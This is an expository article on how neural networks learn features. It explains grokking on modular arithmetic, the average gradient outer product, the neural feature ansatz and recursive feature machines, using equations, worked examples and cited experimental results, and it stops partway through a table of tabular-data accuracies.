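# How neural networks learn features, and what grokking shows about it

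## What feature learning and grokking are

In feature learning, training changes the patterns a neural network uses to make predictions so that they suit the task. For example, a network that detects glasses in photographs starts by giving no part of the picture more weight than another and ends up relying mostly on the upper part of the face. Grokking is delayed generalization. A model answers all its training examples correctly but keeps failing on new ones, and only after much more training does it answer those correctly too. Researchers often study the two together because a model that groks fits the training examples well before it finds the rule behind them, while the two usually happen at the same time.

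### Networks, training and features

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of adjustable numbers (the layer's weight matrix, W) and passes every entry of the result through a fixed nonlinear function φ. A common choice for φ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations, and they form the input to the next layer. With a single hidden layer the whole network is

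f(x) = aᵀφ(Wx),

where x is the input and a holds the weights that combine the activations into an output. Each row of W picks out one direction in the input, in the sense that its activation is large when the input contains much of the pattern stored in that row. A feature is a pattern or direction of this kind, in the input or in a layer's activations, that the model uses to predict.

Training starts with random weights and a set of examples with known answers, called the training data. A loss function measures how far the network's answers are from the known ones, for instance by the average squared difference. Gradient descent moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. Weight decay adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights, so each step also pulls them slightly towards zero. Test data are examples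 the training procedure never uses, and a model generalizes when it does well on them. Large networks can fit even randomly labeled training data, so a perfect score on the training data isn't evidence that the network has found a rule.

*Feature learning in neural networks and kernel machines that recursively learn features* (Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2022) illustrates what feature learning adds by comparing two networks that detect glasses in photographs of faces. In one, the first layer stays frozen at its random starting weights and only the later layers are trained. In the other, the first layer is trained too. Both networks fit the training data, but the one that learns features has the lower test error. A random first layer mixes hair, background and chin into its activations as readily as eyes, and the later layers have only that mixture to work with. A trained first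 layer can amplify the pixels that matter. *How Do Neural Networks Learn?*, a UC San Diego press release on a later version of the work, describes the result as selective attention to areas such as the eyes and nose, where glasses rest. Radhakrishnan and colleagues measure which pixels matter with the average gradient outer product, a matrix that shows which input directions change the output most.

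### Kernel machines, and networks that behave like them

The standard example of a model that does not learn features is the kernel machine. It predicts from similarity to the training examples:

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x).

The xᵢ are the training inputs, k is a fixed measure of similarity (the kernel), and αᵢ is an adjustable coefficient for training example i. For example, the Laplace kernel is k(x, z) = exp(−‖x − z‖/L), which equals 1 when the inputs are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that L controls. The machine can be fitted directly, without gradient descent. If K is the table of similarities between all pairs of training inputs, y is the list of their answers, and K has an inverse, then α = K⁻¹y reproduces the answers exactly. Adding a small constant to the diagonal of K (ridge regularization) gives a smoother fit.

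The weakness is in k. A plain distance between photographs weights every pixel equally, so whatever the αᵢ are, two pictures of the same face against the same wall are close neighbours even if only one of them includes glasses.

A neural network can end up in the same position. Write w for all of a network's weights and w₀ for their starting values. As long as training moves the weights only a little, a first-order approximation describes the output well:

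f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀).

The gradient ∇f(w₀, x) lists how much the output for input x would change with each weight. It depends on x and the random starting weights, but not on training. It is therefore a fixed description of the input, and training only finds the coefficients w − w₀ that multiply it. With squared loss, this amounts to a kernel machine with the similarity k(x, x′) = ∇f(w₀, x) · ∇f(w₀, x′), known as the neural tangent kernel, plus an offset for the network's starting output. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) gave the name lazy training to the case where training follows this approximation closely throughout.

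Chizat and colleagues trace lazy training to the scale of the network's output. Suppose the output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large constant c. A tiny change in the weights is then enough to bring the output to the right value, and the gradient hardly changes over so short a distance. They prove that over any fixed span of training, the weights move at most a distance of order 1/c. Width can have the same effect. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes how, under the usual normalization, internal representations stay essentially frozen when layers are infinitely wide.

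In the rich regime the approximation breaks down, because the activations change substantially and the effective kernel changes with them, towards the function the network has to learn. *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (Karkada, 2024) places both regimes on one scale. The activations of a hidden layer with n units form a vector of length about √n. A training step changes that vector by an amount of order nʳ, where r is between 0 and 1/2 and depends on the initial sizes of the weights and the learning rates. At r = 0, the lazy end, the activations of a layer of 10,000 units change by about 1%, and the proportion shrinks as the layer widens. At r = 1/2, the rich end, the change is comparable in size to the activations, and a larger r makes training unstable. The rich end also requires outputs that start near zero. The regimes are sharply separated only at infinite width, and the transition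 between them is gradual in finite networks.

Chizat and colleagues also measured how much accuracy networks lose under lazy training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A widened version of the image network VGG-11 reached 89.7% test accuracy with ordinary training and 61.7% when linearized. A widened ResNet, another image network, reached 91.0% and 56.7%. These gaps overstate the value of learned features, since the linearized networks also did badly on their own training images (61.0% and 55.0%), which points to a problem with the optimization. An older method with random, unlearned features had reached 84.2%, between five and seven points below the ordinary networks, which is still a large gap on this benchmark. Results about lazy networks still help explain why training converges, but Zhao (2026) cautions in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a theorem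 of that kind may leave feature learning unexplained.

### Modular addition as a table with blanks

With photographs it is hard to say exactly which features a network ought to learn. Modular arithmetic is easier to handle, because the rule is known and the whole set of possible inputs fits in a table. Addition modulo p uses the numbers 0 to p−1 and wraps around at p, as the hours do on a clock face. Modulo 5, for instance, 3 + 4 = 2. Here is the table for p = 5 with ten of its 25 cells hidden:

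| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | ? | 2 | 3 | ? |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | ? | ? | 0 |
| **2** | ? | 3 | 4 | 0 | ? |
| **3** | 3 | ? | ? | 1 | 2 |
| **4** | ? | 0 | 1 | ? | 3 |

The visible cells are the training data, and the hidden cells are the test data. Here the model trains on 60% of all possible pairs, a share called the training fraction. A model that guesses at random gets 1/p of the hidden cells right.

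The model usually receives numbers in a one-hot encoding, which represents each number as a list of p entries, all 0 except for a 1 in that number's place. Modulo 3, the codes for 0, 1 and 2 are (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). For the equation 1 + 2 = 0, the input is (0,1,0,0,0,1), the code for 1 followed by the code for 2, and the target output is (1,0,0).

This encoding removes all information about the numbers' order and size. The code for 3 is as far from the code for 4 as from the code for 50. For two different input pairs, the value of a kernel that depends only on distance therefore depends only on whether the pairs share a number in the same position. The prediction for a hidden cell is then a score for its row plus a score for its column, and no such sum gives the right answer across the whole table. To fill in the hidden cells, a model needs another way to represent the numbers.

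A wave of frequency k on the numbers 0 to p−1 is the function cos(2πka/p) of the number a, or a shifted copy of it such as the sine. The wave completes k cycles as a runs once through the numbers and back to 0. Adding p to a leaves the wave's value unchanged, so it wraps around just as arithmetic modulo p does. A low-frequency wave has nearly the same value at 3 and 4, whereas the one-hot codes for any two numbers are equally far apart. The frequencies k and p−k give identical cosines, which leaves 48 different nonzero frequencies when p = 97. A network with one-hot inputs has to build any such wave in its weights.

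### The discovery of grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, discovered the phenomenon on tables of this sort and reported it in *Grokking* (2022). They trained small transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, to complete tables for addition, subtraction and division modulo 97, several polynomials modulo 97, and the composition of permutations of five objects. They gave the networks each number or permutation as a separate symbol with no internal structure. The networks had two layers and about 400,000 weights, not counting those that encode the symbols.

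In the best-known run, a network learned division modulo 97 from half of the possible equations, or about 4,700. Its training accuracy was nearly perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalizing to the held-out equations until about 100,000 steps, and it needed close to a million to get nearly all of them right. The team left out weight decay in this run to show how late generalization can begin, so an explanation that depends entirely on weight decay cannot account for the result.

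The loss on the held-out equations rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, then fell. While it rose, the network was on average giving less and less probability to the correct answers. Its accuracy stayed near the level of guessing because accuracy counts only whether each answer is right.

The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. Power and colleagues found long delays mainly when the training set was close to the smallest from which a network could generalize within the allotted steps. With more data, the two accuracy curves rose nearly together. On the permutation task, when the network trained on 25% to 30% of the data, removing another 1% increased the median time to generalization by 40 to 50%. Going from 30% to 25% therefore made it five to eight times as long, while the time needed to fit the training data hardly changed. With weight decay, a network needed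 less than half as much data to generalize as with most of the other training changes the team tried.

The networks also had enough capacity to memorize. When Power and colleagues gave some of the training equations wrong answers, every network still reached 100% training accuracy, errors included, and up to 1,000 such errors did little to hinder generalization. But long training does not always lead to generalization. On the polynomial x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks only memorized, even when trained on 95% of the table.

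A two-dimensional plot of the output weights of a network trained on modular addition also gave a first hint of what the successful networks had learned. The numbers formed a closed loop when connected in steps of 8, although the input symbols contain no such loop. The plot shows only the trained network, so we can't tell from it when the loop formed.

Later work found the same delay in other settings. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it on images, language and molecules, and removed it from algorithmic tasks. Radhakrishnan and colleagues made the learned feature directly visible by adding a small star to one corner of pictures of trucks, but not of airplanes. A network fitted the training pictures quickly, and with further training its test accuracy rose from 80% to 99.38% as its first layer came to amplify the star's pixels. But a late rise in test accuracy does not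 prove that a model has learned features, because Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that grokking also occurs in ridge regression, a linear model whose features cannot change. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) treats high training accuracy, the learning of a useful feature and high test accuracy as distinct events, and notes that similar learning curves can have different causes.

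While test accuracy is flat, the features needed to generalize may be growing steadily but still be too weak to change the model's answers. Alternatively, they may form early but be masked by memorized detail that takes a long time to disappear. Test accuracy would stay flat and then rise in either case, so telling the two apart requires measuring the weights and activations during the plateau.

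## The average gradient outer product and the neural feature ansatz

The average gradient outer product (AGOP) is a matrix that describes which input directions influence a model's output. Computing it takes only the model's derivatives, so it applies to kernel machines as well as neural networks. The neural feature ansatz connects this matrix to a network's weights through the conjecture that a trained layer amplifies each direction of its input according to how strongly the network's output depends on that direction.

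### Measuring what a model is sensitive to

Take a model f with d inputs and one output. Its gradient ∇f(x) is a list of d derivatives, one for each input, and each derivative is the rate at which the output changes as that input increases. Multiplying the gradient by its own transpose gives a d×d matrix, the outer product. Its entry in row u and column v is the derivative for input u times the derivative for input v. The AGOP is the average of these matrices over the n training examples:

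G = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ.

For example, let f(x) = x₁x₂, where x has three entries that are each 1 or −1, and let the data contain all eight combinations. The gradient is (x₂, x₁, 0), so the diagonal entries of its outer product are x₂², x₁² and 0, which always equal 1, 1 and 0. The only other entries that can differ from zero are x₁x₂, which averages to 0 over the data. G is therefore a diagonal matrix with entries 1, 1 and 0, where the 0 corresponds to the third input, which doesn't affect f. Averaging the gradient itself would miss the two useful inputs, because x₁ and x₂ both average to 0. The outer product squares the derivatives before they are averaged, so positive and negative effects don't cancel.

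The entries off the diagonal matter when the output depends on a combination of inputs. For f(x) = x₁ + x₂ the gradient is (1, 1, 0) everywhere, and G has four 1s in its upper left corner. For any direction z of length 1,

zᵀGz = (1/n) Σᵢ (∇f(xᵢ)·z)²,

which is the average squared rate of change of the output along z. Here it equals 2 along (1, 1, 0)/√2 and 0 along (1, −1, 0)/√2, since raising one input and lowering the other leaves their sum unchanged. As Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) point out in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, the direction with the largest value is the top eigenvector of G. (An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix only stretches, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretching.) G can thus pick out a pattern spread over thousands of pixels as easily as a single pixel.

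A model with several outputs has a gradient for each one. These gradients form the rows of the Jacobian J(x), and the AGOP becomes G = (1/n) Σᵢ J(xᵢ)ᵀJ(xᵢ), the sum of the AGOPs for the separate outputs. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) explains that each diagonal entry is then the average squared length of the vector of output derivatives with respect to one input coordinate. Networks that add modulo p need this version because they have p outputs. For a deeper layer, the formula is the same, but the derivatives are taken with respect to the activations that enter the layer.

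G describes how the model's output responds to small changes in input near the data, whether or not the function the model has learned is correct. If the output is flat around every training example and jumps somewhere between them, G is zero even though a larger change in input would alter the output.

### Origins in statistics

Statisticians studied this matrix long before anyone applied it to neural networks. They wanted to find the few directions on which a function of many variables depends. A multi-index model is a function of the form f(x) = g(Ux), where U has r rows and r is much smaller than d. By the chain rule, its gradient is ∇f(x) = Uᵀ∇g(Ux), which is a linear combination of the rows of U. G therefore has at most r nonzero eigenvalues, and their eigenvectors lie in the span of those rows. Given G, one can discard all other directions and fit a function of r variables instead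 of d.

A statistician has only noisy samples of f and must estimate its gradients from them. Hristache, Juditsky and colleagues (2001), in *Structure Adaptive Approach for Dimension Reduction*, did this iteratively. Their first estimate of the derivatives gives rough directions, which help improve the next estimate. For up to three relevant directions, they proved that the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2), so four times as much data halves it. Trivedi, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *A Consistent Estimator of the Expected Gradient Outerproduct*, studied the average gradient outer product over the whole distribution of inputs. The AGOP is the finite-sample version of this matrix. The best estimators of the matrix take a lot of computation, but Trivedi and colleagues proved that a rough estimator that takes much less still converges to the correct matrix as the data grow. They used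 it to improve predictions on real classification and regression tasks.

*The Expected Jacobian Outerproduct* (Trivedi and Wang, 2020) later extended the method to problems with many classes. *Efficient Estimation of the Central Mean Subspace via Smoothed Gradient Outer Products* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2023) obtained the n^(−1/2) rate for a broad range of input distributions.

Exact derivatives of a neural network's fitted function take little computation. But because they are derivatives of the network, they reveal the directions that matter in the task only to the extent that the network has learned the task.

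### The conjecture and its exponent

Radhakrishnan and colleagues brought the matrix into the theory of neural networks in 2022. They compared it with the neural feature matrix WᵀW of each layer. When a direction z enters the layer, the squared length of what comes out (before the nonlinear function) is ‖Wz‖² = zᵀWᵀWz. So WᵀW measures how much the layer amplifies each direction, just as G measures how much the output responds to it. The neural feature ansatz is the conjecture that in a trained network

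WᵀW ∝ Gˢ

for every layer, where G is the AGOP with respect to that layer's input. The power Gˢ has the same eigenvectors as G, and its eigenvalues are those of G raised to the power s. An ansatz is an assumed form for an answer, adopted because it is useful and checked afterwards.

Some resemblance between the two matrices is automatic. Write the network as f(x) = g(Wx), where g stands for everything after the multiplication by W. The chain rule gives

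G = WᵀKW,

where K is the average of ∇g∇gᵀ, the AGOP with respect to the numbers that the layer passes on. If W sends a direction to zero, that direction can't affect the output, and both WᵀW and G vanish on it. The reverse doesn't follow. Suppose one hidden unit copies x₁, another copies x₂, and later layers use only the first unit. Then WᵀW treats both inputs alike, while G is zero for x₂. The ansatz rules out such waste: a trained layer shouldn't amplify what the rest of the network ignores.

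The exponent s differs between publications. Radhakrishnan and colleagues stated the ansatz with s = 1. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024), a study of grokking in modular arithmetic, uses s = 1/2. A network with one input and one hidden unit, f(x) = w₂w₁x, shows where both values come from. Here WᵀW is w₁² and G is w₂²w₁². If w₂ stays fixed during training, G is a constant times w₁², so s = 1. If both weights change, the gradient for each weight is the other weight times a common factor, so gradient descent with very small steps changes w₁² and w₂² at the same rate. If the weights start equal in size, they stay equal, so G = w₁⁴ and s = 1/2.

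Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Drusvyatskiy (2024), in *Linear Recursive Feature Machines provably recover low-rank matrices*, proved the corresponding statement for whole matrices. Their networks are linear, which means that they have no nonlinear function between layers. With two layers, the weights are balanced if W₁W₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀW₂. Balanced weights stay balanced under gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and therefore

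G = W₁ᵀW₂ᵀW₂W₁ = W₁ᵀW₁W₁ᵀW₁ = (W₁ᵀW₁)².

Taking the square root gives s = 1/2 for the first layer. More linear layers lower the exponent further.

### Evidence from trained networks

The largest test in the 2022 paper covers 121 classification tasks on tabular data. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network with five hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units on each task. For each layer, they then computed the Pearson correlation between the entries of the neural feature matrix and those of the AGOP, with s = 1. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of entries are identical except for scale and a constant shift. The median correlation was above 0.85. Each trained neural feature matrix had a consistently lower correlation with its value before training.

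On CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs, the match in the first layer was closer still. The correlation was 0.970 for a network that detects neckties, 0.991 for rosy cheeks, 0.993 for a five o'clock shadow and 0.998 for smiling. The first-layer matrices have 27,648 rows and columns, one for each color value of each pixel, and their top eigenvectors looked the same. The match was weaker in deeper layers. In a network for rosy cheeks with 64 units per layer, the correlations in layers two to five were all above 0.78, compared with 0.99 in the first.

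Two choices in the design favor the ansatz. The first-layer weights started very close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.0001 on the tabular tasks. On those tasks, the team also subtracted the starting weights from the trained ones before computing WᵀW, so the figure of 0.85 is based on the change in the weights during training, not the final weights. Both choices remove the random starting values, which would not be expected to match G.

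Networks trained without any such adjustment are a harder test. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks*, examined standard image networks already trained to classify photographs from the large ImageNet collection. A convolutional layer applies the same small weight matrix to every patch of an image, so they averaged the gradient outer products over patches. In AlexNet and VGG13, two well-known convolutional networks, the correlation exceeded 0.9 in every convolutional layer. Correlations were lower before training.

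However, a high correlation is poor evidence about the exponent, because nearly any exponent fits well when one direction dominates. Suppose G has eigenvalues 1 and 0.01. Its square root has eigenvalues 1 and 0.1, so the weaker direction is ten times as strong. Yet the cosine similarity of the two matrices (their dot product as lists of numbers, divided by the product of the lists' lengths) is still 0.996.

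### A lipstick detector that relied on the eyes

The diagonal of G or of WᵀW has one entry for each pixel and color, so it can be displayed as a picture of which parts of an image a network uses. Radhakrishnan and colleagues did this for a network trained on 40,000 CelebA photographs to tell whether a person is wearing lipstick. The network was right on 90.79% of the test photographs, but both diagonals were brightest around the eyes.

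To check this, they edited the test photographs. Pasting one person's lips onto every face removed all information about lipstick from the mouth, but accuracy fell by only 3.66 percentage points. Replacing the eyes instead, with the AGOP's diagonal as the mask, lowered it by 27.22 points, to about 64%. A likely reason is that people who wear lipstick often wear eye makeup too. The two edits may differ in area, so the ratio of the two drops has no precise meaning, but the first edit would have lowered accuracy much more if the network had relied mainly on the lips.

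Features like these, which correlate with the answer but aren't what the question is about, are called spurious. The AGOP gives a feature a high value when changing it changes the output, even if the feature is spurious. In another experiment, the team joined each CIFAR-10 photograph to a handwritten digit that indicated the same class. The network relied on the digit, the simpler pattern, and ignored the photograph.

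The diagonal also identifies pixels that are sufficient for a task. Radhakrishnan and colleagues kept the 2% of pixels with the highest diagonal values in the first layer's neural feature matrix, blanked out the rest, and trained new networks from random weights on the masked images. On many of the CelebA tasks, the new networks were more accurate than the originals. The improvement must come from the selected pixels, since the new networks inherited no weights from the originals.

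### Proofs for special cases

The simplest proof covers a network trained on a single example (x, y). Let f(z) = g(Bz), where B is the first weight matrix, the rest of the network g stays fixed, and B starts at zero. With squared loss, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η is

B ← B + η (y − g(Bx)) ∇g(Bx) xᵀ.

Whatever the values of the other factors, every step adds some column of numbers times the row xᵀ. So B always has the form αxᵀ, where the column α changes from step to step. It follows that

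BᵀB = (αᵀα) xxᵀ.

The gradient of the network at any input z is ∇f(z) = Bᵀ∇g(Bz) = (αᵀ∇g(Bz)) x, a multiple of x. Its outer product is therefore a multiple of xxᵀ, as is BᵀB. The two matrices are proportional at every training step, for any differentiable g, unless one of them is zero. If B started at random values instead, BᵀB would also contain terms from those initial values, and the two matrices would no longer be proportional.

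The proof is exact, but it tests little. With one example there is only one direction to learn, and the learned "feature" is the example itself. Every power of xxᵀ is also a multiple of xxᵀ, so the result is compatible with any exponent. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved four more cases:

| Network | What changes in training | Steps | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, with a fully connected first layer | First layer, from zero | 1 | g(0) = 0, and the gradient of g at 0 is not zero |
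| Two linear layers, one output | First layer, from zero | Any number | Infinite width; random, fixed output weights |
| Two linear layers, one output | Both layers, the first from zero | 2 | Infinite width; random starting output weights |
| Deep ReLU network | Nothing; the first layer is arbitrary | None needed | Gaussian inputs; random later layers of infinite width; an average over the output weights; gradient independence |

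All four allow any number of examples, but the first three still involve a single direction. For example, after one step from zero, B is a column times the row Σᵢ yᵢxᵢᵀ, so both matrices are multiples of vvᵀ with v = Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. On the second step, the gradients ∇g(Bxᵢ) start to differ between examples, and the argument no longer holds. A linear network with one output has the same gradient everywhere, so its G also contains at most one direction. These results therefore can't show that a network ranks several features in the right order.

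The result for deep ReLU networks covers many directions. It relies on gradient independence, the assumption that one can replace a weight matrix with a fresh random copy when computing gradients. Under these conditions, every hidden unit has the same influence on the output on average, so K is a multiple of the identity matrix, and G = WᵀKW is proportional to WᵀW. But this holds for any W, including an untrained random one. The result explains why s = 1 is natural when the later layers are random, but not why the match appears in networks whose later layers have learned something. The 2024 proof for linear networks handles many directions with all layers in training, but it assumes balanced weights and no nonlinearity.

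### How gradient descent aligns weights with gradients

Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, set out to explain the match in trained networks. They started from G = WᵀKW and asked why it resembles WᵀW when K is far from the identity. Their main example is the function

y = x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ + x₄x₅ + x₅x₁,

with Gaussian inputs that include many irrelevant ones besides these five. After training, the standard deviation of K's eigenvalues was 5.9 times their average, whereas for the identity it would be zero. The cosine similarity between WᵀW and G was 0.93 all the same. Beaglehole and colleagues then replaced K with a matrix that had the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors. The similarity fell to 0.53.

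In that control, having W on both sides of K is enough to produce a similarity of about one half in this example, so the natural baseline for correlations like the earlier ones is well above zero. The rise from 0.53 to 0.93 comes from the alignment of K with W, meaning that the hidden directions that receive the strongest signals from W are also the ones the later layers respond to.

The form of the weight updates suggests why they align. Let uᵢ be the gradient of the output with respect to the hidden values Wxᵢ, and let ℓᵢ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the output on example i. The update from this example is

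−η ℓᵢ uᵢxᵢᵀ.

This change in W shifts the layer's output for the input xᵢ along uᵢ or in the opposite direction, where uᵢ is the hidden direction in which the network's output responds most. K is the average of uᵢuᵢᵀ, so it is largest along directions that many of the uᵢ share. The changes in W and the matrix K are therefore both built from the vectors uᵢ.

For the very start of training, Beaglehole and colleagues turned this into a calculation. They considered only the change in the weights, Δ = W − W₀. Stack the uᵢ as the rows of a matrix U and the inputs as the rows of X, and put the ℓᵢ on the diagonal of a matrix D. After a short first stretch of training, Δ is proportional to UᵀDX, which gives

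ΔᵀΔ ∝ XᵀD (UUᵀ) DX and ΔᵀKΔ ∝ XᵀD (UUᵀ)² DX.

The two expressions differ only in that one contains the matrix UUᵀ and the other contains its square. The two matrices have the same eigenvectors, and they are proportional if all the nonzero eigenvalues are equal. Otherwise, squaring exaggerates the differences between eigenvalues, but the two results often remain similar.

They also proved that the correlation tends to 1 in one idealized setting, but only at the very start of training. The inputs are distributed uniformly on a sphere in very many dimensions, the network has one infinitely wide hidden layer and initially outputs zero, and part of the target function is linear. The theorem also restricts the smoothness of the activation function and the number of examples. In this limit the uᵢ are so alike that the direction Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ dominates both matrices, as it does after one step from zero.

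The evidence for later training is experimental. In fully connected, convolutional and attention layers, the correlation between ΔᵀΔ and ΔᵀKΔ was high early on. The correlation for the full weights rose towards that level as the changes outgrew the initial values. This explains why the initial scale matters. When the initial weights were large, the network stayed in the lazy regime. W₀ continued to dominate, WᵀW still looked like the identity at the end of training, and the ansatz failed along with feature learning.

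Alignment also depends on the data, so the ansatz doesn't follow from gradient descent alone. Beaglehole and colleagues constructed inputs and labels for which UUᵀ and its square lead to very different matrices, and the correlation at the start of training was low, as they had calculated.

### Correlation and cause

Radhakrishnan and colleagues describe the AGOP as the mechanism by which networks learn features, but their correlations support a weaker claim. Gradient descent never computes G, and G is itself a function of W, so a match at the end of training can't show that one produced the other. On the alignment account, the hidden gradients uᵢ shape both the weight updates and K, which is enough to correlate the two matrices. Mikhail Belkin, a coauthor of the 2022 paper, was more cautious in the UC San Diego press release, where he described a mechanism "explaining at least some of" how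 networks pay selective attention.

Beaglehole and colleagues came closer to a causal test by changing the training rule so that the first layer took large steps of fixed length and the other layers took tiny ones. On the five-variable function, the correlation between WᵀW and G then came close to 1 at every starting scale, and both matrices became more like the true gradient outer product of the target. But the new rule did this by making the first-layer weights move further, which could have improved the match and the features separately.

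A network that has learned its task also need not satisfy the ansatz. Tansley and colleagues found a small ReLU network that computes its target exactly but does not satisfy the ansatz for any exponent. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025) derives a different formula for WᵀW from the conditions that hold when training ends.

A separate question is whether the AGOP contains enough information to learn features, and an experiment can answer it without a neural network. A kernel machine has no weight matrix that could adapt to the task, but it does have gradients. The recursive feature machine computes G from these gradients, uses it to reweight the input, and fits the kernel machine again. If useful features appear, G was sufficient to produce them, although neural networks might still learn the same features in another way.

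## Recursive feature machines

Radhakrishnan and colleagues introduced the recursive feature machine (RFM) in 2022. They applied it to kernel machines, but the procedure works with any differentiable model.

### The algorithm

In an RFM, the kernel compares inputs through a d×d matrix M. The distance D between two inputs x and z is given by

D² = (x − z)ᵀM(x − z).

When M is the identity matrix I, this is ordinary distance. When M is diagonal, each diagonal entry sets how much a difference in that input counts, and entries off the diagonal allow M to weight combinations of inputs. Multiplying every input by M^(1/2) and then using an ordinary kernel has the same effect. *K-Inverse-RFM* uses three kernels of this kind:

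| Kernel | k(x, z) |
|---|---|
| Laplace | exp(−D/L) |
| Gaussian | exp(−D²/L) |
| Quadratic | (xᵀMz)² |

As before, L sets how quickly similarity falls. The quadratic kernel uses a weighted dot product instead of a distance, and a machine built on it can represent only weighted sums of products of two inputs.

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Set M = I.
2. Fit a kernel machine with this M, which gives the coefficients α = (K + λI)⁻¹y, where λ is zero or a small ridge constant.
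3. Compute the AGOP G of the fitted predictor f.
4. Replace M with Gˢ and return to step 2.

The 2022 version uses the Laplace kernel with s = 1 and λ = 0. According to *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026), s = 1/2 is now the common choice. Another matrix that ranks input directions can replace G, and *The Features at Convergence Theorem* gives one.

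Radhakrishnan and colleagues call the method backpropagation-free. Backpropagation computes how the loss changes with every weight of a network by working backwards from the output through the layers, and gradient descent needs this calculation at every step. An RFM finds α by solving a system of linear equations instead. It still uses derivatives, but they are derivatives of the output with respect to the input, and for the Gaussian kernel they have a simple formula:

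∇f(x) = −(2/L) M Σᵢ αᵢ k(xᵢ, x)(x − xᵢ).

Because the formula includes the factor M, the gradient is zero along any direction to which M gives zero weight. The next G therefore also gives that direction zero weight, and no later round can restore it.

### Two rounds on a small example

Take four training points, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and let the correct answer be the first input, x₁. The second input, x₂, is irrelevant. With a Gaussian kernel, L = 4, s = 1 and no ridge constant, M stays diagonal and the calculation can be done by hand:

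| Fit | Weight of x₁ in M | Weight of x₂ in M | Slope along x₁ | Slope along x₂ | Prediction at (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Second | 0.34 | 0.072 | 0.84 | 0.035 | 0.87 |
| Third | 0.71 | 0.0012 | 0.69 | 0.0006 | 1.00 |

The slopes are the sizes of the derivatives at the training points, and the next fit uses their squares as weights. All three fits reproduce the four training answers exactly, but they differ on new inputs such as (1, 3), where the correct answer is 1.

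The first fit depends on x₂ even though the answers don't. Raising x₂ above 1 moves the input (1, 1) further from all the training points, so its similarities to them fall and the prediction drops towards zero. But the slope along x₁ is larger, because the answer changes from 1 to −1 in that direction. The AGOP turns this difference into a ratio of almost five to one between the weights, and the second fit depends much less on x₂. After another round, the ratio is nearly 600 to one. Two points that differ only in x₂ then have a similarity of 0.999, compared with 0.37 at the start.

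The exponent s determines how fast this happens. Once the weight of x₂ is small, each round replaces it with about a quarter of its square if s = 1, but only halves it if s = 1/2. A larger exponent therefore removes irrelevant inputs faster, but it can remove a useful input if the first fit gives that input too little weight.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues saw the same process on the photographs of trucks and airplanes with a small star in the corner. The RFM classified every training picture correctly from the first round, but its test accuracy began at 55.8%, close to guessing, and reached 100% as M concentrated on the star. This is delayed generalization without gradient descent, and it also occurs when RFMs learn modular arithmetic. On 12 CelebA tasks, the top eigenvector of M correlated above 0.99 with the top eigenvector of a trained network's first-layer neural feature matrix. The AGOP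 of a kernel machine is therefore enough to find the main first-layer feature on these tasks.

### Finding the features before the predictions are accurate

The method needs a first fit that contains some information about the relevant directions. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026) proved in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* that a rather poor fit can be enough. They studied inputs with d entries, each 1 or −1 at random, and a target that is a polynomial of a few unknown linear combinations of those entries.

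With about d^(p+δ) examples, where δ is between 0 and 1, a kernel machine learns only the part of the polynomial with degree at most p. Its error stays large if the higher-degree part is substantial. But if the low-degree part depends on all the relevant directions, and those directions are not too concentrated on a few inputs, the top eigenvectors of the AGOP still converge to those directions as d grows.

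One of their test functions shows the difference. It is

z + (z⁴ − 6z² + 3)/√24,

where z is an unknown combination of 100 inputs. The first term is linear, so its direction can be found with a number of examples on the order of d^(1+δ), which is 1,000 for δ = 1/2. Without reweighting, an accurate fit of the fourth-degree term takes on the order of d⁴, or 100 million. These are rates of growth, so the actual numbers could differ by large constant factors. In experiments with d = 100, the first fit often found the direction while its test error was still large, and five further rounds reduced the error substantially.

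Zhu and colleagues also proved that the first update stretches the relevant directions relative to the others. They add a small multiple of I to G before each update so that no direction drops to zero. The proof covers only the reweighting. The experiments support the conjecture that the second fit learns higher-degree terms from the same order of magnitude of data.

Without the linear term in the test function, the theorem would give no guarantee unless the number of examples exceeded the order of d⁴. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) points out that the amount of data an RFM needs depends on what its kernel can learn before the reweighting.

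### Results on tabular data

Tabular data have a fixed set of columns, as in a spreadsheet of medical records. In 2022, Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested RFMs on the same 121 tabular tasks they had used to test the ansatz:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| RFM with Laplace kernel | 85.37% |
| Laplace kernel without feature learning | 83.76% |
| Random forest, the best of 179 methods in an earlier comparison | 81.96% |
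| Neural network | 79.37% |

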